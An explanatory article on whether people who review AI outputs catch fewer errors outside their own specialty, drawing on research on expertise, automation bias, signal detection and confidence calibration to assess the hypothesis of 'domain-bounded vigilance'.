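# Domain-bounded vigilance: how reliably people judge AI outputs outside their expertise

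## What is the worry about reviewers outside their specialty?

Domain-bounded vigilance is the unproven hypothesis that people who check AI output become worse at catching errors outside their specialty, without a matching drop in confidence.

In a hypothetical case, a cardiologist reviews two treatment plans drafted by an AI system. The first puts a patient with a mechanical heart valve on apixaban, a newer blood thinner. The cardiologist rejects it at once, because patients with such valves need warfarin. The second starts a patient with gout on a full dose of allopurinol, the usual drug, but the patient's notes also list azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system. Allopurinol blocks the breakdown of azathioprine, which can then build up and damage the bone marrow. A rheumatologist would very likely notice the interaction. The cardiologist, who has seen plenty of gout and recognises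 the usual drug, may well approve the plan and feel about as sure as with the first.

In both mistakes, the plan recommends a standard drug that one line in the notes rules out. The cardiologist is a specialist on the valve but an adjacent reviewer on the gout, meaning someone who judges output in a neighbouring field. A tax lawyer would be a distant reviewer of both plans, but hardly anyone would ask one to sign them, and most would refuse. An adjacent reviewer would plausibly be asked and agree.

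### Why so much rests on human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to guard against risks that remain after technical safeguards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, where clinicians act on its warnings and a senior radiologist audits the results. In their account, whether an overseer catches errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and whether the available interventions work. A senior radiologist is well placed to check a radiology tool, but a general-purpose chatbot answers questions from every field, and its answers are often reviewed only by the person who asked, who may not have the expertise to spot errors.

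The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only where it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Approval from a reviewer who could not have spotted the error does not meet that standard. It may even do harm, because badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, as Gaube and colleagues warn.

Developers need human judgement earlier, while they are training the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters, who are people paid to score or compare AI outputs, say which of several answers is better. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and use its scores to train the first model towards outputs that people rate highly. If a rater prefers a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, the reward model can learn the same preference and apply it to many outputs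 that no person reads.

Van der Lee and colleagues reviewed how researchers use people to evaluate machine-generated text and found domain experts in only 28% of the studies. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) cites this figure in arguing for more expert evaluators. The figure covers only evaluation studies, and the share of experts among paid raters in model training could be higher or lower.

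Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. One way to test such a method is sandwiching, in which non-specialists supervise a model with its help and specialists check the result.

Automation bias, a term from psychology, is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and give too little weight to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. That result does not depend on the participants' field. Automation bias could make the cardiologist miss the valve error too, so the hypothesis requires that reviewers miss more errors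 outside their specialty than automation bias alone would explain.

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. It matters here because a well-calibrated cardiologist would feel less sure about the gout plan and could ring a rheumatologist.

### An anecdote, and two senses of "vigilance"

In the speech *Why Speculate?*, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a well-known folk version of the worry. A reader opens a newspaper to an article on a subject they know well, such as physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton, and finds it full of mistakes, sometimes with cause and effect reversed. Exasperated or amused, the reader moves on to the international news and reads it as though it were more accurate. "You turn the page, and forget what you know," Crichton said. He called this the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, and joked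 that he used the famous name to make himself and the effect sound more important.

Crichton's newspaper story is an anecdote, not an experimental result, and he told his audience at the start that he would offer his views without any factual support. The story also depends on the foreign pages being as bad as the science pages, which may not be true of a given newspaper. And it is mostly about a reader who catches errors but fails to hold them against the paper. The cardiologist's problem is slightly different, because the cardiologist may never see the second error.

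In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use "epistemic vigilance" for the mental mechanisms that guard people against being misinformed by others. They distinguish vigilance towards the source (whom to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). Crichton's reader lapses in vigilance towards the source, while the cardiologist lapses in vigilance towards the content.

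The two can compound each other. Sperber and colleagues point out that an informant may be competent on one topic and not on another, so trust ought to vary with the topic. But keeping track of this takes mental effort, and people commonly fall back on a general impression of how competent someone is. A reviewer who cannot check the content of an answer has little else to rely on. An impression formed over weeks of good answers about heart valves is a poor guide to whether an answer about gout is correct.

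"Vigilance" also has an older, more ordinary sense: staying alert through a long and mostly uneventful watch. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) use the word in this sense in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, when they warn against relying on doctors' watchfulness to keep medical AI safe. A tired reviewer misses errors in every field, and shorter shifts might help, but rest will not supply a fact about azathioprine that the reviewer never learned. Domain-bounded vigilance is about checking what others tell us, though any experiment on it has to hold fatigue equal, or the effects of fatigue will be hard to separate from those of missing expertise.

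### Three claims that could fail separately

The hypothesis bundles three claims, and evidence could bear out one of them while sinking another.

The first claim is that people detect errors less reliably outside their specialty. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. In that study, people evaluating language models' answers tended to trust fluent, well-organised text. They filled gaps and smoothed over contradictions themselves, and often skimmed or matched keywords when they should have analysed the answers. Reviewers who know less about the subject presumably rely more on such surface cues. The claim would be supported if the same people caught a smaller share of errors outside their field than within it, when the errors were no harder in themselves. If the share were the same, the claim would be wrong, and the other two claims would lose most of their interest.

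In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) goes further and predicts that experts will do worse than complete novices on problems that resemble those in their own field but have different underlying causes. Domain-bounded vigilance does not require this, because the cardiologist may do much worse on gout than on valves and still do better than a layperson. Mars presents a theory with no new data, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

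The second claim is that reviewers' confidence does not fall as much as their accuracy. To test this, researchers need a confidence rating for each verdict. Suppose a reviewer's verdicts are right 90% of the time in their specialty and 70% of the time in a neighboring field. A drop in average confidence from 90% to only 85% would support the claim, while a drop to 70% would count against it. Even when average confidence matches accuracy, however, the ratings may not help identify the wrong verdicts. Someone who is "80% sure" of every verdict and right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but gives right and wrong verdicts the same rating. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) draws this distinction for the confidence scores of AI systems, and it also applies to people.

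*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were correct. The experiments varied the explanations but not how far the questions were from participants' fields, so they make the second claim plausible without testing it.

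However, people who feel more capable are less willing to defer to outside guidance, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). In an experiment with 249 people, also described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. So an overconfident adjacent reviewer might reject good answers as well as, or instead of, approving bad ones. A test that counts only missed errors would not detect these wrongly rejected answers.

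The third claim is that reviewers do not notice when they have left their specialty. It differs from the second because a cardiologist can know that gout belongs to rheumatology and still be too sure of the verdict. A study could test the third claim by letting reviewers hand cases to a colleague. The claim gains support if reviewers keep the cases they go on to get wrong and hand over hardly more as the subject moves away from their own. It fails if referrals rise as accuracy falls, and the practical problem is then much milder. Mars suggests this failure to notice could happen because an expert's pattern recognition works just as smoothly on familiar-looking material from another field, so the expert never feels the uncertainty that would prompt a second look.

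The ideal experiment would give the same people planted errors at several distances from their field, mixed in with correct outputs, and record their verdict, their confidence and any wish to refer the case. The hard part is making the errors equally difficult to detect. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants chose the legal provision that applied to a piece of online content, with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times as high when the assistant's error was out of scope as when it was a near miss. If a researcher happened to plant near misses in rheumatology and out-of-scope errors in cardiology, anyone would appear to show domain-bounded vigilance.

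Having cardiologists and rheumatologists both review both sets of plans helps show whether one set is harder. If both groups do worse on the rheumatology plans, those plans are harder. If each group does worse on the other specialty's plans, the more likely cause is that they are reviewing outside their field.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) carried out part of such a test in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience rated educational videos with the help of an AI judge, some of whose scores the researchers had replaced with wrong ones. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors. The researchers left out errors that a rater could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. That made sense for their purpose, but those errors matter most here.

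### Counting what gets through

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring this kind of checking with signal detection theory, which separates how readily people flag outputs from how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones. It starts from the hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The hit rate means little alone, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%.

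Imagine that each output arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for correct outputs form a bell curve, and those for wrong outputs form a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags an output. A more cautious reviewer has a lower threshold and gets both more hits and more false alarms. Getting more hits at the same false-alarm rate requires a higher d'.

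Dong and colleagues report that their raters' agreement scores separated planted errors from correct outputs with an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen planted error had a 77% chance of looking more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output. Under the bell-curve model, this corresponds to a d' of about 1.0, or roughly 40% of errors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs in each of two neighbouring fields, and 100 of each thousand are wrong. The same reviewer checks both batches, with a hit rate of 70% in their own field and 30% in the other. The false-alarm rate is 10% in both.

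| | Own field | Neighbouring field |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.81 | 0.76 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 30 | 70 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Correct outputs approved | 810 | 810 |
| All approved outputs | 840 | 880 |
| Errors among approved outputs | 3.6% | 8.0% |

A manager who has tested the reviewer only in their own specialty, and assumes the 70% hit rate applies everywhere, will promise that about 3.6% of approved outputs are wrong. In the neighbouring field, the figure is 8.0%. It would be 10% with no review at all, so review there lowers the error rate by only two percentage points, while still sending back 90 correct outputs.

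Telling the reviewer to be more careful could catch more errors, but it would also cause many more false alarms. With a d' of 0.76, the reviewer could get back to a 70% hit rate only by lowering the threshold until they flagged about 41% of the correct outputs, or about 367 instead of 90.

The manager may also draw the wrong conclusion about the AI. Without an answer key, the manager sees only the number of flags, 160 in the first field and 120 in the second, and may take the lower number as a sign of better work. A manager who assumed a 70% hit rate in both fields would infer from the 120 flags that only about 33 of the thousand outputs were wrong and that 10 of those slipped through. The system would then seem three times as reliable in the field where the reviewer is weakest, and the manager would expect 10 errors among the approved outputs when there are 70.

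## How much of an expert's skill survives outside the specialty?

The hit rates of 70% and 30% in that example are made up. Research on expertise gives some idea of how large the real drop might be, but in most of these studies people solved problems themselves, whereas a reviewer has to find the mistake in someone else's solution.

### Skill as a store of familiar cases

Much of this research starts from chess. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon argued that masters find good moves largely by recognising patterns of pieces they have seen before. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) cite Chase and Simon's estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the masters' superior memory for positions largely disappeared.

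The same idea seems to apply to other professions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but researchers worked out which signs they were using by asking them about particular incidents. A few of those signs were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so an experienced nurse from an adult ward might have taken them to mean that the baby had no infection.

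If skill works like this, it should extend to cases that resemble those the expert has seen, and weaken as the resemblance fades. The gout plan is hard to judge because most of it resembles what the cardiologist has seen, and only the azathioprine makes it a different case.

### How far performance falls

Chess players specialise too. Many play only certain openings, the standard sequences of first moves, and each opening leads to its own kinds of position. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2009), in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, tested expert players who had different specialties but were about equally strong overall. The players had to remember positions and solve problems from both inside and outside their own openings. Within their own openings, they performed at around the level of players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

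One standard deviation on the chess rating scale is 200 points, roughly the gap between a grandmaster and a master. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. A 200-point drop is large for a professional, but a grandmaster who plays like a master is still far better than almost everyone else.

In their own openings, the players also considered fewer lines of play and followed each one further than they did in other openings.

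A study of physicians is closer to the cardiologist's situation. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, asked 32 physicians from four subspecialties of internal medicine to work through four patient cases each. The physicians tended to "pull" cases towards their own specialty. They generated more diagnoses from within it than from outside, and rated those diagnoses as more probable. A cardiologist with the same habit might check the gout plan carefully for harm to the heart and still miss harm to the bone marrow.

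Weingarten, Lloyd and colleagues (2002) compared hospital care by subspecialists working outside their specialty with care by general internists and by subspecialists working within their specialty. Scott and Campbell (2018), in *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, cite that study as evidence that specialists outside their area diagnose less efficiently and give lower-quality care than generalists, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The adjustment may not have removed every difference between the patients, but the comparison with generalists suggests that a specialist in a neighboring field may not be the best substitute for the right specialist.

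Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) tested experts further outside their specialty than either medical study did. They asked participants to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to say how they would increase it. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in other areas, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

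*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) reports that political scientists approached a political problem in much the same way whether or not they specialized in the Soviet Union. They spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. Chemists and undergraduates went almost straight to a long list of concrete solutions, and the chemists did no better than the undergraduates. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The other political scientists still knew how to approach the problem but apparently lacked the knowledge to support an answer in detail.

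Schunn and Anderson also describe an experiment by Schraagen (1993), who asked people to design a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Psychologists from other areas worked as systematically as specialists in sensory psychology, but other specialists judged the sensory psychologists' designs to be much better. The outsiders' designs were logical but unlikely to work, for various practical reasons. A reviewer from a neighbouring field might well approve a plan with that kind of flaw, because the reasoning is sound and the reviewer has never had to deal with the practical details where the problems lie.

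### When a familiar answer gets in the way

Stored patterns can also stop an expert from looking further. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. The "smothered mate", a famous sequence that players learn early, took five moves. A less familiar solution took three.

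Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them found the shorter mate this time, so they had been capable of finding it before. The researchers also showed both solutions to twelve other experts and asked them to guess how many players at each level would find the shorter one.

| Level of player | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Other experts' guess |
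|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | – |
| International master | 50% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 59% |

Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate, typically for seven to ten seconds, whether or not they found one. The researchers gave weaker players only the position without the smothered mate, and those about three standard deviations below the international masters found the shorter mate 63% of the time. The familiar solution had therefore lowered the international masters' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker.

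This happened inside the players' own field, so it is not an example of domain-bounded vigilance. But an AI system's answer can have the same effect as the smothered mate. A reviewer who sees the usual gout drug may stop looking after a few seconds. The analogy is imperfect because the smothered mate still wins the game, so the players who chose it missed a better answer, whereas the cardiologist approves a dangerous one.

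The results also count against the idea that expertise itself is the problem. The best players were not blocked at all. The researchers also showed the position with both solutions to some players below candidate master, and none of them found the shorter mate. So there was no sign of experts doing worse than novices, as Mars predicts for misleadingly familiar problems, although Mars's prediction is about problems outside the expert's field.

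### Fractionated and brittle expertise

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions worked well. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but found that they mostly agreed.

Kahneman and Klein (2009) set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A firefighter's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. Long-range political forecasts fail the first, because political events are too unpredictable to offer reliable cues.

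The cardiologist has trouble with gout because the second condition isn't met. Drug interactions are regular enough to learn, and rheumatologists do learn them, but the cardiologist has had little practice with this one. Feedback may be poor as well. Scott and Campbell note that doctors who discover an earlier colleague's diagnostic error rarely tell that colleague, so a specialist could keep making the same mistake outside the specialty for years.

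Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" when professionals have real skill in some of their tasks but not in others, and they think this is the norm. Auditors may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company will do well commercially, but not whether its shares are underpriced.

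In each of these examples, the gap in expertise is within a single profession. If that is typical, a job title is a crude guide to what someone can review. A cardiologist who mostly implants pacemakers may have only adjacent expertise on some questions about heart valves, while one who runs a clinic for transplant patients may know azathioprine well. Testing reviewers on the particular kind of task would be safer than relying on their specialty.

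In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Kilov compares experts to brittle software, which seems reliable until an unusual input makes it fail. Kilov reports that surgeons become skilled at a procedure by practising it, and that this skill does not carry over even to similar procedures. Accountants with long experience were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that had replaced a rule they knew. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts' play suffered more than novices' did.

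Some of this evidence is weaker than it first appears. The bridge experts lost more than the novices did, but they had more skill to lose, and Bilalić and colleagues point out that the experts still outplayed the novices under the new rules. They also argue that changing the rules creates a different game, at which nobody is yet an expert. They mention another study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass, but a better-controlled replication found the opposite. The accountants are a more worrying example, because laws and medical guidelines change, and a specialist may keep applying the old ones.

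Kilov accepts that brittleness comes in degrees and that some skills, such as reading, generalise well. But Kilov argues that people can know a general rule of thinking and still be unable to apply it outside their specialty. Someone judging a study of a new way to teach mathematics, for example, may know that the study needs a control group and that the two groups of children should be alike in every relevant respect. But children differ in countless ways, and it takes knowledge of research on mathematics education to say which differences matter.

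### What does carry over

Schunn and Anderson tested this directly, with some more encouraging results. They gave 10 psychology professors and 30 undergraduates a real question: why do people remember material better when they space out their study sessions? Four of the professors did much of their research on memory. The other six worked in social or developmental psychology and had done little or no memory research. The two groups of professors had similar experience and publication records.

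Each participant had up to 40 minutes to choose between two theories by designing experiments on a computer, which simulated the results. The researchers scored ten general research skills, such as designing experiments that bear on the theories and ignoring small random differences in the data. They also scored three skills that depended on knowing about memory. One was varying the type of memory test, which memory researchers know often affects the results.

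The two groups of professors did equally well on the general skills, and far better than the undergraduates. For example, more than a third of the undergraduates justified their verdict on at least one theory with opinion alone, and none of the professors did. The specialists did far better than everyone else on the memory skills, where the other professors did no better than the undergraduates.

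This goes against a common view of expertise. The National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000), for instance, attributes experts' advantage to extensive knowledge that shapes what they notice, not to general abilities or strategies. Schunn and Anderson suggest that science may differ from chess because scientists constantly face new problems and cannot rely as heavily on recognition. The social psychologists in their study had clearly learned something that worked outside social psychology, in a field separate enough that the two groups of professors attended different conferences and published in different journals.

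The participants' final verdicts on the theories are this experiment's closest equivalent to spotting an error. The simulated results strongly contradicted one theory, which all four memory researchers rejected, but far fewer of the other participants did. The second theory fitted most but not all of the results, and the professors were more likely than the undergraduates to notice where it failed. General skill therefore helped participants find faults, but it was not enough for most of the outsiders to reject the theory that the results strongly contradicted.

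With only four specialists and six outsiders, the exact proportions mean little. The researchers also used a much looser statistical threshold than usual to mark differences between groups, because they expected to miss real effects otherwise. Participants had to produce their own evidence, so the memory researchers may have reached the right verdict because they had designed more informative experiments. The other professors might have done just as well with the same results.

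### Closeness can also make reviewers harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that evaluators gave lower scores to grant proposals that were closer to their own field. This complicates the evidence so far, in which being closer to the subject looked like an advantage. The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 pairs, and compared each proposal's subject with the evaluator's expertise.

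Evaluators judging work in their own field may have seen real weaknesses that more distant evaluators missed, which would mean their sensitivity (d') was higher. Or they may have been stricter about work in their own field, which would mean their threshold for flagging was lower. We cannot tell which from the scores alone, because research proposals have no answer key.

Both explanations could apply to people who review AI outputs. Suppose specialists flag more of everything in their own field, including correct answers. Their hit rate would be lower outside the specialty even if they could tell right from wrong equally well in both places. An experiment that reported only hit rates would therefore overstate the loss of skill.

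### A gradual slope or a sharp drop?

How quickly expertise declines outside the specialty seems to depend on the kind of expertise. Field-specific knowledge seems to drop sharply even in a neighbouring field. Schunn and Anderson's social and developmental psychologists did about as well as undergraduates on the memory skills, and in the Soviet study even the other political scientists gave only short arguments. General skills hold up much better in a neighbouring field but may decline in more distant ones. In the Soviet study, the chemists did no better than the students, although Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them.

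How steeply a reviewer's hit rate falls outside their specialty may depend on how many of the errors take specialist knowledge to see. In an invented example, a reviewer catches 80% of contradictions and faulty sums in any field. Of the errors that take specialist knowledge to see, the same reviewer catches 80% in their own field, 20% in a neighbouring one and 10% in a distant one. If half of all errors take specialist knowledge, the overall hit rate falls from 80% in the reviewer's own field to 50% in the neighbouring one and 45% in the distant one. If nine in ten do, it falls from 80% to 26% and 17%. Two studies of equally good reviewers could therefore report very different drops. If AI systems make fewer contradictions and faulty sums as they improve, and their remaining errors mostly take specialist knowledge to see, the drop would become steeper even if reviewers stayed equally skilled.

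The ability to catch any single error may not decline gradually with distance from the specialty. A reviewer either knows, for example, that allopurinol blocks the breakdown of azathioprine or does not. A gradual decline appears only in the average over many errors, and it will be gentler between fields that share a lot of knowledge. Cardiologists and rheumatologists have the same basic medical training and many patients in common, so the average drop between them could be modest even if specialists in one field completely lacked certain knowledge from the other.

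The chess result fits this reading, since a player outside their favourite openings still knows a great deal about the middle of the game. It is also the only one of these results on a scale that allows a rough comparison of sizes, but it has only two points, inside and outside the specialty. One standard deviation of chess skill also doesn't convert into d', because the standard deviation measures differences between players.

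### Solving a problem and checking an answer

Experts' ability to check an answer may hold up better outside their specialty than their ability to produce one. Kahneman and Klein note that exceptional chess players such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, though those grandmasters could recognise the idea as sound once someone led them through it. They also cite a test that asks for a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", but everyone can see that it is right. Similarly, a cardiologist who could not have written the gout plan might still be able to judge it.

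People often fail to check even when checking is easy. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the total would be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. About half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. The students all had the knowledge to catch the error, whereas a reviewer outside their field often doesn't and is also less likely to notice that an answer needs a second look.

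Recognising a good answer also differs from noticing what is missing from one. A reader can confirm "sky" from the word itself, but can't check the gout plan that way because its sentence about allopurinol doesn't mention azathioprine. The cardiologist would have to read the patient's list of medicines looking for a possible interaction, and knowing which drugs to look for is part of a rheumatologist's training. Experiments that give physicians wrong advice come closer to this situation than any of the chess or research-design studies. On the present evidence, experts' ability to check answers probably carries over well to other fields when the errors are visible in the answer itself, but poorly when only someone with the right background would think to look for them.

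## Do people know when a question has left their field?

The drop in skill would do less harm if reviewers could tell when to hand a case over. Whether they can is partly a question about confidence, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### Two ways for confidence to go wrong

A calibration curve plots the share of answers that are right at each level of confidence people report. A perfectly calibrated person's curve is a straight diagonal, because 70% of the answers they give at 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. Most people's curves run below the diagonal. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are typically right about 60% of the time when they say 70%, and about 75% of the time when they say 90%. Even answers that people called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, and people trusted those answers enough to risk money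 on them.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Here are three invented reviewers who each gave twenty verdicts and got fourteen right.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Right verdicts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% on all twenty | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
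| Ben | 90% on ten, 50% on the other ten | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 90% on all twenty | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's confidence helps find the wrong verdicts. If Ben sent the ten doubtful cases to a specialist, one wrong verdict would remain. Ada would have to pick ten cases at random, which would leave about three wrong verdicts. Cleo would probably see no reason to send any cases.

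The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of right answers, and resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the answers people were sure of and the ones they doubted. Resolution improves Ben's score by 0.04, and calibration error worsens Cleo's by 0.04. The last term depends only on accuracy, and is 0.21 for someone who is right 70% of the time and 0.09 for someone who is right 90% of the time. A reviewer's Brier score will therefore usually get worse outside their specialty even if they know their limits perfectly, so a study that reported only this score could not settle the hypothesis's second claim, that confidence falls less than accuracy.

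### Harder questions bring more overconfidence

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people who know more also know more about how much they know. They found that this is true up to a point. People who did poorly tended to be the most overconfident, and calibration was best when people got about 80% of the questions right. When questions were easier than that, people became underconfident. Psychologists use the term "hard-easy effect" for this pattern, in which confidence changes with difficulty but not by enough.

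The hard-easy effect could produce the pattern in the second claim even if leaving one's field has no separate effect on overconfidence. If errors in rheumatology are harder for a cardiologist to see, the cardiologist will probably be overconfident about them, but perhaps no more so than about equally hard errors in cardiology. An experiment would need difficult cases from inside the specialty to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of leaving the field. The result would also affect the choice of remedy, since a warning that a question is outside the user's field would not cover the hard cases within it.

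Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that, on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they have done but also believe they have done worse than others. So a cardiologist could correctly rank themselves below every rheumatologist in the hospital and still expect to catch most of the errors in a gout plan. Whether they refer the case may depend on which judgement they act on.

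### The same people inside and outside their field

The closest thing to a direct test is *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), which put the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Half of the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group answered half the questions in its own field and half outside it. For each question, participants gave a range that they were supposed to be 90% sure contained the true figure.

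When the answer was a percentage, participants' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time in their own field and 41% outside it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the answer was a quantity, such as a number of students, the ranges contained it 43% of the time in their own field and 36% outside it. Participants were badly overconfident even in their own field, and only slightly more so outside it.

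Knowledge still made a difference. On the percentage questions, people's ranges were narrower and centred closer to the truth in their own field. Outside it, their guesses were worse but their ranges were wider, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. People had apparently sensed that they knew less and widened their ranges by about the right amount, though they were already far too confident in their own field. This counts against the second claim, which holds only if the gap between confidence and accuracy grows outside it.

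The adjustment failed on the quantity questions. The students gave narrower ranges than the professionals even for the IT industry, which they knew less about. The true values for that industry averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students had trouble making their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. They regard this result as an exception, but it may be the more worrying one for reviewers, because someone who doesn't know a field's normal values also has little idea how far off a wrong one could be.

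In a second experiment, 136 other students guessed how the participants had done on the percentage questions. They expected people's ranges to contain the correct answer 75% of the time in their own field and 48% of the time outside it. The 48% guess was close, but the 75% guess was much too high. A manager with the same expectations would trust people too much when they answered within their field and be fairly realistic about them when they answered outside it.

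Neither group in this study was checking anyone's work, and the students' and IT professionals' fields are far apart. The result might not hold for neighbouring specialties, where more of the material looks familiar. Not all studies find that knowledge leaves overconfidence unchanged. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that experts had expected to be right 75% of the time, but laypeople were even more overconfident, including those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

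In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock compared forecasts inside and outside the forecaster's specialty on a much larger scale, using predictions by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They did about as well outside their specialty as specialists did within it, both in calibration and in telling likely events from unlikely ones. Here even the first claim of the hypothesis, that skill drops outside the specialty, seems to fail. But long-range politics offers few reliable cues, as Kahneman and Klein point out, so the specialists may have had little forecasting skill to lose.

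Specialists can also be confident when they are wrong. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts, and their resolution was similarly low. Compared with the invented reviewers, they were better than Cleo but not much like Ben. This makes specialists a weaker benchmark, since a rheumatologist may also be confidently wrong about gout, though less often than a reviewer from an adjacent field.

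Telling experts about their mistakes may not correct this either. Rutgers' *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies, with data including chief financial officers' stock market forecasts and baseball umpires' calls. After hearing that they had been wrong, experts were more likely than novices to respond with overconfident predictions.

### Unfamiliar fields and familiar words

The third claim is that reviewers don't notice when they have left their specialty. People do notice when someone names the field for them. Hansson, Buratti and Allwood (2017), in *Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines*, asked people in history, medicine, physics and psychology how much they knew of everything there is to know in various branches of each discipline. In one of their two studies, 141 people with doctorates estimated about 26% on average for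 their own discipline and 8% for the others, while first-year students estimated 16% and 9%. The people with doctorates therefore rated their knowledge higher than the students did in their own discipline, but not in the others.

Hansson and colleagues did not test whether the ratings were accurate, and they compared whole disciplines with clear names. An AI system's answer may move into another field without any indication. A plan for treating heart failure might include one line on adjusting a dose for a patient's kidneys, and a cardiologist may see nothing in the wording to show that this line needs a kidney specialist.

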